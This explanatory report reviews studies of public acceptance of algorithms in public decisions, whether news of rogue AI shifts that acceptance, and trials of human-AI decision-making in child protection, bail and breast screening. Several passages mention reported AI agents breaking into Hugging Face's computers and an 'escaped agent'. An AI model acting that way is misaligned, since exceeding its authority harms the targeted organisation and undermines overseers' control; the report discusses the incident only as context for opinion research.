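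*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,143 UK residents in this way in December 2019. Participants made five choices between systems for deciding work visas and five between systems for local parking permits. Some read that officials had little discretion over parking permits because location decided who got one, while others read that officials had a lot of discretion because they judged need and caring responsibilities. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

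| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm correct 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Appeal possible | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Cost of £10 instead of £100 | +8 | +18 | +18 |
| Details of the algorithm available | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Officials make 25% of the decision instead of none | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

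For visas, giving officials three-quarters of the decision had about half the effect of a right to appeal and less than a quarter of the effect of raising the algorithm's accuracy. For parking permits, the effects of involving officials were so small that they could be due to chance. If the effects are real, people wanted officials to have only a small part in the decision where discretion was wide, perhaps because they doubted that a council officer would judge their needs fairly.

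Horvath and colleagues also expected people to be more tolerant of a system's other faults when a human contributed to the decision, but they found little evidence of this. People disliked inaccurate systems and systems without an appeal about as much when officials made most of the decision as when the algorithm made all of it. This suggests that a government that refuses appeals cannot make up for it by involving a person in the decision.

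The experiment probably understates how much people value having a person involved. Even the description of the fully algorithmic option included the words "an administrator processes the application", so readers could imagine someone supervising it. "75% of the decision" is also hard to picture, and having that share doesn't necessarily mean having the power to overrule the result. The effect sizes also depend on the ranges the researchers chose. Accuracy would surely have mattered less if it had varied only between 95% and 99%. Finally, a parking permit matters much less than early release from prison, where Kern and colleagues found one of the strongest preferences for a person.

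### Reasons and hearings in place of a person

If people value an appeal more than routine human involvement, other safeguards, such as an explanation, might also make an automated decision acceptable. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's programme. Some letters carried an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated.

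The letters also varied in how much they explained. In the daycare case, some told the mother, Ms L, only that her child had no place. Others added that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, or set out the general rule. The fullest letters explained her own case, giving either a causal explanation (the centres she had picked had no free places) or a counterfactual one (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further from home).

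When the letters did not discuss the individual case, people rated the human decision as fairer than the automated one by more than 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.17 points with a causal explanation and 0.21 with a counterfactual one. Giving individual reasons improved the ratings of both kinds of letter, but it helped the automated letters more.

Giving reasons raised ratings more than adding a signature did. The estimates imply that people would rate an automated letter with a causal explanation about 0.64 points higher than a signed letter with no reasons. An uninformative sentence about following the regulations also raised the ratings of both automated and signed letters, but it did not close the gap between them.

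Because Henning and Langenbach wrote the explanations themselves rather than taking them from a working system, this last result suggests that an authority could improve its ratings with a clear and plausible reason that had little to do with how its model reached the decision. Such a reason would not help the person affected, who needs one accurate enough to contest. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged childcare claims could not have told parents the true reason their claim was flagged, because the officials did not know why the score was high.

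Another possible substitute is a hearing, in which the person affected can give their side before the decision is made. Henning and Langenbach cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the right to a hearing made automated decisions seem fairer. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a dispute that affects whole communities. In the summer of 2022, the researchers asked 1,205 Germans about the choice of sites for wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI system proposed sites using technical, geographical and local acceptance data. In the other version, a citizens' council proposed them. The regional authority had the final say in both.

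Participants found the two processes about equally fair and equally likely to achieve their aims. They rated the hybrid lower only on whether people like them could influence the decision, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The AI system took account of local opinion, but people apparently did not see a dataset about their views as a chance to express them. Lünich and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because the two processes also differed in how citizens took part. They add that planning authorities don't routinely hold citizens' councils, so the gap might have been smaller if the hybrid had been compared with ordinary planning by officials.

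### Judging an imaginary official

Most of these results come from people who read a paragraph about a decision that would never affect them. The paragraph often describes the human as doing a good job. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, for example, told participants that the official would "in each case conduct an in-depth analysis". Real applicants have no such assurance, and the official may have only a few minutes for each file. Participants may therefore be rating a more careful review than institutions provide.

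Participants in these experiments, like poll respondents, give up nothing by preferring a human. The study by Horvath and colleagues came closest to requiring a trade-off, and there having a person involved mattered much less to participants. The experiments by Kares and colleagues are another reason for caution, since people who said they trusted the automated system less than a human accepted its shortlists about as often as a human's.

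Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend the method by citing tests in which vignette studies predicted real behaviour remarkably well. Those studies encouraged people to compare options with different attributes, so they support Horvath and colleagues' design more directly than Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's, in which each participant saw only one procedure.

People may also judge a bad decision differently when they receive it than when they imagine it. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments on decisions that were good or bad for the participants themselves. When the decision went against them, participants thought AI was fairer than a human because they saw it as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened this preference. A rejected applicant may therefore accept a refusal more easily from a machine than from a manager who might have disliked them. Henning and Langenbach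 found the opposite for the refused daycare place, but their participants were reading somebody else's letter.

### Accuracy, control, a hearing or accountability

People want a person involved partly because they expect more accurate decisions. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, participants expected an algorithm combined with a full human analysis to be the most accurate procedure, which explains a considerable part of why they rated it fairer than a person deciding alone. They also rated an algorithm deciding alone as less fair than a person alone, but expected accuracy does not explain this, because they thought the two were about equally accurate (4.83 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.90 for the person). Better accuracy figures would therefore not remove the whole objection to algorithms deciding alone.

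Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their properties to holidaymakers about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal rentals. The owners' opinions of the decision-maker depended on whether a person took part, what kind of model was used and where the data came from. The team then tested these features in an experiment with 223 people, and only the presence of a person had a clear effect.

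Participants thought that a person and an algorithm together had more ability and benevolence than an algorithm alone, and probably more integrity. These are the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust, but only ability and integrity were associated with higher ratings of fairness. People seem to want someone competent who follows acceptable principles, and a sympathetic official without these qualities may not make the process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues advise public agencies to design the work so that officials can intervene effectively, and to involve the people affected in deciding how.

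The evidence that people want control is strongest for users, who chose adjustable forecasts when their own money depended on the result. Decision subjects cannot adjust the output, so their nearest equivalent is an appeal or a hearing. Appeals did well in the only experiment here that made people choose between them and other benefits. The evidence on hearings is more limited, but it also suggests that people want them.

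Of the reasons people might want a person involved in a decision, these experiments test accountability least. The closest test is the signature on Henning and Langenbach's letters, which indicated that a person had made the decision and could in principle answer for it. Once the letter explained the individual case, the signature raised ratings by only about 0.2 points. But nobody in the experiment could call the official, complain to a superior or find out later that the decision had been unlawful. Australians who received Robodebt notices had reasons to want a responsible person that readers of an imaginary letter don't have, and ratings collected minutes after reading the letter cannot measure those reasons.

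## Whether alarm about rogue AI affects acceptance of ordinary decision systems

The people in those experiments judged algorithms that might be inaccurate or unfair, not AI that might escape human control. Someone who answers the same questions today may also have read about AI agents breaking into another company's computers. That news could change their opinion of a parole score or a hiring tool, change only the conditions under which they would accept one, or make no difference.

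### Three hypotheses

The spillover hypothesis is that fear of rogue AI spreads to everything people call AI, so a break-in by AI agents makes people less willing to accept software that ranks job applicants. The oversight hypothesis is that the fear makes people want a person in charge, but they still accept the algorithm if a recruiter or judge can overrule it. The separation hypothesis is that the fear doesn't affect how people judge ordinary decision systems, perhaps because they know that a loan formula cannot attack anyone.

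| Hypothesis | Support for an algorithm deciding alone | Support for a person and an algorithm together | Support for a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Oversight | Falls | Rises | Unchanged |
| Separation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A fall in support for full automation could reflect either spillover, in which people drop the algorithm, or oversight, in which they keep it but add a person. Researchers have to check which of these people choose. The oversight effect has little room to appear in American polls, because fewer than 10% of people in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide parole alone. Even if all of them came to want a person involved, support for hybrid decisions would rise by less than ten points.

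### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest relevant experiments tested a different worry, that talk of human extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias. If it does, concern about bias should fall after people read about extinction. It should rise if alarm about extinction spills over to ordinary AI systems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

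Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings.

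| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
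| Immediate harm would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Immediate harm would matter | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance even if all were false. They conclude that the headlines did not consistently distract people from immediate harms.

The results also suggest that a small spillover is possible but a large one is unlikely, at least from headlines. The rise of 0.18 in February is consistent with spillover, but the June experiment found a smaller rise that was not statistically significant after the correction. The P value for the June rise implies a range of about 0.02 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of existential and immediate risks also formed two distinct clusters, which suggests that people do not have a single fear of AI.

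However, Hoes and Gilardi measured how dangerous people thought AI was, not whether they would accept it in a hiring or parole decision. Someone can believe that AI can be biased and still want a doctor to use it. The headlines also came from a debate about what AI might do one day, and an attack that has already happened may be more persuasive.

Extinction may also be a weak campaign theme. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that those about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than those about extinction. If so, extinction campaigns create less alarm that could spread to ordinary decision systems. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they measured concern rather than acceptance.

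### From one failed algorithm to the next

The evidence for spillover is stronger where two systems do the same job. In one experiment in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), 205 people read about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, and others that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong.

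Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, people consistently expected more errors from a second algorithm than from a second official. In one study, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the official (d = 0.36), so a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version had a 60% chance of giving a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other version. The gap was almost the same in a nationally representative sample reading about British welfare payments and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology.

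The researchers think the gap arises because people see algorithms as much alike but know that officials differ. To test this, they told some participants that states hired different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had little in common. The gap shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19, too small to distinguish from chance. People who did well on a quiz about AI generalised as much as those who did badly, but people who were uncomfortable with technology generalised more.

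Generalising from one algorithm's mistakes to other algorithms could keep people from help they need. Participants read about either an algorithm or a person making mistakes in calculating disability benefits, then imagined that their own state used the same kind of decision-maker. Those in the algorithm group said they would be less likely to apply for the benefit than those in the other group.

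Every participant in these studies read about a failure. Without a control group that read no bad news, we can't tell how much the article lowered confidence and how much people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes. Longoni and colleagues argue that a general dislike of algorithms would not have disappeared when they described the algorithms as varied. That is a good argument, but a control group would have been a more direct check.

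In one of the studies, which is also relevant to oversight, all 304 participants read that most disability calculations in Michigan had been wrong and then considered a similar programme in Ohio.

| Failure in Michigan | Who would decide in Ohio | Expected risk of error (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Another algorithm | 5.39 |
| Person | Another person | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | A person, assisted by another algorithm | 4.30 |

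After reading about an algorithm's failure, people were much less worried about a person and an algorithm working together than about another algorithm working alone. The oversight hypothesis predicts this, and Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight stops people from generalizing the failure. But people may expect a person and an algorithm to make fewer errors together even when they haven't read about a failure, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants did.

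A hacking agent and a parole score are much less alike than Michigan's and Ohio's benefits systems. If distrust spreads between systems that people see as similar, the Hugging Face attack should reduce trust in a parole score less than another parole score's failure would. Calling both the agent and the score "AI" could make them seem more alike, but the contractor experiment suggests that an agency could limit the loss of trust by explaining how its formula differs.

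People may also draw different conclusions from different kinds of failure. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on an economics blog, reproduces the abstract of a study in which people judged AI by what humans find difficult. They read too much into AI's failures at tasks people find easy and its successes at tasks people find hard. Breaking into a company's servers is hard for most people, so news of the attack could make AI seem more capable in general while giving people reason to doubt that it will stay within its authority. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, AI's perceived ability would rise while its perceived integrity fell. Someone who saw AI this way might well want the algorithm's estimate but also want a person to control the algorithm.

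### What an experiment would have to test

No published experiment appears to have shown people news or fiction about rogue AI and then measured whether they would accept an algorithm in hiring, medicine or court. The effect of the word "rogue" is also largely unknown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that humanlike descriptions may make speculative agents vivid, but concludes that the causal role of these descriptions needs further study.

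Experiments on related questions give reason to expect a mixed answer. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025) compared how 1,491 Americans reacted to news of AI advances and of other scientific advances. They trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. Fear was the main explanation for the gap in linguistics but not in every field. If a general fear of AI had driven the responses, the gap would probably have been more uniform. However, the study did not directly test alarm about rogue AI, because participants read only about advances.

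Reminding people of AI can even make them judge human decision-makers more harshly. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which people estimated their risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI or by human recruiters. Florian Stoeckel, a political scientist at Exeter, suggests that once people can imagine AI as an alternative, they may question whether a human decision is always best. The university adds that this could lead some citizens to support more use of AI.

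A direct test would randomly assign people to read about the Hugging Face attack, a scandal like Robodebt, a break-in by human hackers, or an unrelated topic. They would then say whether a person, an algorithm or both should decide on jobs, diagnoses and parole. Including the break-in by human hackers would show whether any alarming story about computers has the same effect. The questions could call the algorithm "AI" for half of each group and "a scoring formula" for the other half, to test whether the shared label makes fear of rogue AI spread to ordinary decision systems.

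Such a test is affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in one answer, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people per group,

or about 6,300 for four groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Comparing the two labels within a group would take a larger sample, and a second questionnaire some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

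### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Without such an experiment, the next best evidence comes from surveys that repeat the same questions. The most useful one predates the 2026 incidents but covers the kinds of decisions at issue here. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023 about seven uses of AI, including hiring, loans, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. Between the two surveys, ChatGPT was released, and leading AI scientists and company heads issued a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

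| Best way to decide, average of seven uses | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a person checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The spillover hypothesis fits this shift better than the oversight hypothesis, which predicts that support for hybrids should rise. Support for the two kinds of hybrid together fell by 5.4 points, while support for a person deciding without AI rose by 7.5. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Still, two-thirds of answers in 2023 favoured a hybrid, so most people had not turned against algorithms with a person involved.

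The questionnaire in both years included an instruction to think of present-day AI and its obvious extensions, not of Skynet or HAL 9000. If respondents followed it, they were not picturing a machine uprising when they rejected AI in hiring. A year of alarming news may still have made them more uneasy about AI in general, but so may seeing ChatGPT make things up or worrying about their jobs. The survey had no question about fear of rogue AI and cannot separate these causes.

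### American polls around the July attack

American polls from 2026 have closer timing but vaguer questions. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March) | 39% (June–July) |
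| Rutgers | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 46% (late 2024) | 46% (July–August 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |

Of the four, only Quinnipiac's poll has surveys clearly before and after the announcement. The two-point fall between them is well within the margin of error for the difference, which is about 4.7 points if the September poll was as precise as the March one. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before the attack, from 44% in April 2025, and then stopped rising.

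The second survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's announcement, so it is of little use for measuring opinion afterwards. It does show how much answers changed between surveys before the announcement. Most of the same people took part both times, and their expectations of AI hardly changed. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, so the survey could detect large changes in opinion.

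Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the 39% in September was the highest since polling on the question began in March. The three-point rise is small enough to be due to chance, and both the August and September polls followed the attack. By September people had other reasons for concern. A researcher had just left Anthropic over fears for humanity's future, and 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development.

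None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the attack, because the whole country could hear about it, which left no similar unexposed group to compare. If the attack alone had made four more people in every hundred expect harm, while six others stopped expecting it because they had found AI useful, Quinnipiac would have recorded the same two-point fall. Comparing people who followed the story with people who did not would not solve the problem, since those who followed it may already have been more worried.

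An overall figure can also stay the same while opinion shifts widely within groups. The Rutgers figure stayed at 46% even though Democrats and Republicans swapped places. People can also become more afraid of rogue AI without changing their answer about daily life, since few expect an escaped agent to affect their commute or shopping.

Polls after July show strong demand for control. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. This finding concerns how governments supervise companies, not whether a loan officer should check a credit score. The poll also gives no earlier figure for the same question, so it cannot show that the attack increased the demand.

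The Rutgers survey could provide a better test, because some people answered its questions about hiring, loans and parole before OpenAI's announcement and others after it. The published summary combines the two groups, but comparing them would show whether support for AI in those decisions changed within days, and whether people who turned against full automation chose a hybrid or a person alone. The researchers would have to check that early and late respondents were otherwise similar, and they could miss a small change because only a minority accepted AI in any of these roles.

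## How human–AI hybrids perform in trials and in use

Most people want a person involved in important decisions, but that person may not improve the decisions. Researchers have tested this in more than a hundred experiments and a few trials in working institutions. The results depend heavily on whether researchers compare the human–AI hybrid with an unaided person or with the algorithm alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the machine

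*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, the effect size d corrected for small samples. A positive number means the hybrid did better.

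| The hybrid compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever of the two was better alone | −0.23 |
| The better one, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better one, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better one, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |

Giving people an AI's advice usually helped them. But when the AI was already better than the people, they usually did worse with its advice than the AI did alone. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People judging the reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice.

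People are bad at detecting lies. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people the verdicts of a supposed AI lie detector. Their involvement either worsened its performance or made no difference. The more confident the verdict, the more they departed from it, especially when it accused someone of lying. This was partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies, but they may also have been reluctant to call somebody a liar.

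Results varied very widely between experiments around the average of −0.23, which covers only the kinds of performance that researchers measured, such as accuracy. The comparison is also slightly biased against the hybrids, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be slightly inflated by chance. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the result provides little evidence about other arrangements, such as having a person and a machine decide separately.

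### Practice and feedback

People may also use AI badly because the experiments give them no chance to learn how good it is. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants learned the outcomes.

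Human–AI hybrids did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone when there was feedback on outcomes (g = 0.12), and slightly worse when there was none (g = −0.17). The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may only make advice more persuasive unless people can check whether the advice was right.

This evidence is tentative. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 results, and its range of plausible values includes zero. No experiment in the set randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger, Burton and colleagues say that only experiments with such random assignment can establish the cause.

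Trials outside the laboratory often have the same gap. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm repeatedly. They split its total effect into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

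The immediate effect is what happens when someone first uses the algorithm, and the habituation effect is the further change with continued use. Suppose a tool at first prevents 10 errors in every 1,000 cases, but doctors then grow careless and make 6 errors they would otherwise have avoided. A short trial would show 10 fewer errors, but the lasting reduction would be 4. If doctors instead learned when to distrust the tool, a short trial would understate its value.

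Learning is also harder for a parole board than for a participant in an experiment, because the board waits years for its results and gets them only for the people it releases.

### Child protection in Colorado

In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. They have only a few minutes for each family and investigate about 30% of them. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial conducted there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children. For about half the families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. For the rest, the screen showed no score.

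The formula used several hundred items, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, and had an AUC of 0.76. None of the items covered the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud.

Grimon and Mills tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury-related admissions, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, and none of the six differences was statistically significant on its own. All six measures were lower, though, and most other ways of combining them gave similar results. The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one county and needs to be replicated.

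The teams investigated no more families than before, and no more of the high-scoring children, so they did not get these results by obeying the score. They seem to have chosen better among the rest, because investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the score. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a family's history, which let workers focus more on what was new.

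The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law did not allow it. For example, the state requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and so might get a low score. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by taking the children whose teams had no score, ranking them by risk and supposing that the county had investigated the top 30%.

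Where the workers had made the same choice as this rule, the researchers already knew the outcome. Where the workers had investigated and the rule would not have, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. Where the rule would have investigated and the workers had not, the researchers tried a range of values for how much a visit would have helped.

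Under realistic values, the children whose teams had the score did slightly better than those in the simulation, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. It is therefore unproven that people and the algorithm together protect children from harm better than the algorithm alone. There is more evidence that they are fairer, since the simulated rule would have investigated Hispanic and low-income families more often than the workers did, with no sign of a greater benefit to those families.

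### Bail in Wisconsin

The bail experiment in Wisconsin had a less encouraging result. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk score before deciding whether defendants had to pay cash bail to go free before trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

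Accuracy is hard to measure here because nobody can see what a defendant held on bail would have done if released without it. Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose the judge sees 1,000 defendants without scores and releases 700 without bail, of whom 140 get into trouble. The judge sees another 1,000 with scores and releases 720 without bail, of whom 150 get into trouble. Let N be the number in each group who would get into trouble if released without bail. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

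Correct decisions without the score: 560 + (N − 140) = N + 420.

Correct decisions with the score: 570 + (N − 150) = N + 420.

The first number in each line is how many people the judge rightly released, and the bracket is how many the judge rightly imposed bail on. N cancels when researchers compare the two lines, so they don't need to know it to tell that the score made no difference.

The same method can give only a range, not an exact figure, for an algorithm deciding alone, because the algorithm would release some people on whom the judge imposed bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues still concluded that replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This result is an exception to the long record of formulas outperforming experts, and it gives institutions a reason to test each tool where they plan to use it.

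The trial involved only one judge, who saw scores in some cases and not in others. The judge could have applied lessons from the scores to the cases without them, which would hide a benefit. Wang and Baiocchi report that an earlier analysis of the trial found no such effect but may have been too weak to detect it. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial, in Utah, to assess and improve the instrument.

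### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials, in Sweden, tested something close to the combination of a person and an AI that most Americans chose in the Quinnipiac poll on medical scans. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

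*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for almost 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or ordinary screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
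| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Mammography screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. No other trial here shows such clear gains in both accuracy and workload.

The effect on women's health is less certain. The published rates, applied to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. But about 82 cancers were found between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that chance could explain. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might never have caused harm, or might have been safely left until the next screening. The trial met its main aim, which was to show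 that the rate of cancers found between screenings was not much worse with AI support.

The trial also had no group in which AI read the mammograms alone, so it does not show how much the radiologists add to the AI. It does show that one or two radiologists with AI can do better than two without it.

### Judging before or after the machine

Human reviewers are most useful when the algorithm is wrong, but that is also when its output can mislead them. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people resist this bias better if they form their own opinion first.

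In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and its rating for the third contradicted the statements. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and half saw the rating first.

In the case that the AI got wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its rating were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the rating and had to confirm or change their judgment. After that, only 43.2% were correct, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

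Only 25 of the 150 people ended up agreeing with the AI's mistake. Many others moved to "medium", apparently as a compromise between the AI and the witnesses. An official who compromises in this way with a wrong risk score might believe that they had exercised independent judgment.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI's rating to guilt, people who had not seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. Once both groups had seen the AI's rating, only about 30% of each got all three misleading cases right.

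The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of the effect may differ among professionals. Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia, and they cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Of the prisoners it rates as high risk, 18% reoffend. The low rate of disagreement may reflect automation bias, but officials could also be agreeing with many low-risk ratings that are correct. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what the officials would have decided without the tool.

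Agudo and colleagues suggest that a person should decide first, an AI should give a second opinion, and a third party should settle any disagreement.

### A second person to break ties

Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree comes close to that proposal, because a second person decides only if the first person and the AI disagree.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of cases, and the decision stands. They disagree in 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 38% of cases, and the second person gets 70% of those right. The final accuracy is

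0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 82.6%,

using an average of 1.38 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three people would be right 78.4% of the time and need 2.42 judgments, even if it consulted the third person only to break a tie.

The method overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it. This is worthwhile if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI, which with human accuracy H and AI accuracy M means that

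M < H² / (H² + (1 − H)²).

For H = 70%, the limit is about 84.5%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same procedure would be right only 86.8%, so the people would make the decisions worse.

The gain is smaller when the person and the AI make the same errors. Some cases mislead everybody, such as a prisoner with a terrible record who never offends again. In the table's second column, the person and the AI are as accurate as before, but they are wrong on the same cases more often.

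| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 65% |
| Only the person right | 14% | 5% |
| Only the AI right | 24% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 15% |
| Final accuracy | 82.6% | 79.0% |

When the AI and the first person are both wrong, they agree, so nobody calls the second person. The final accuracy is now slightly below the AI's own 80%. Even this assumes that the second person is still right in 70% of the disagreements. The first person was wrong in most of those cases, and a colleague with the same training may well make the same mistake.

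The method's advantage over a majority vote of three people varied with the task across Berger and colleagues' six datasets. The last column shows this advantage in percentage points.

| Task | Cases | People | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
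| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| World events, first set | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| World events, second set | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

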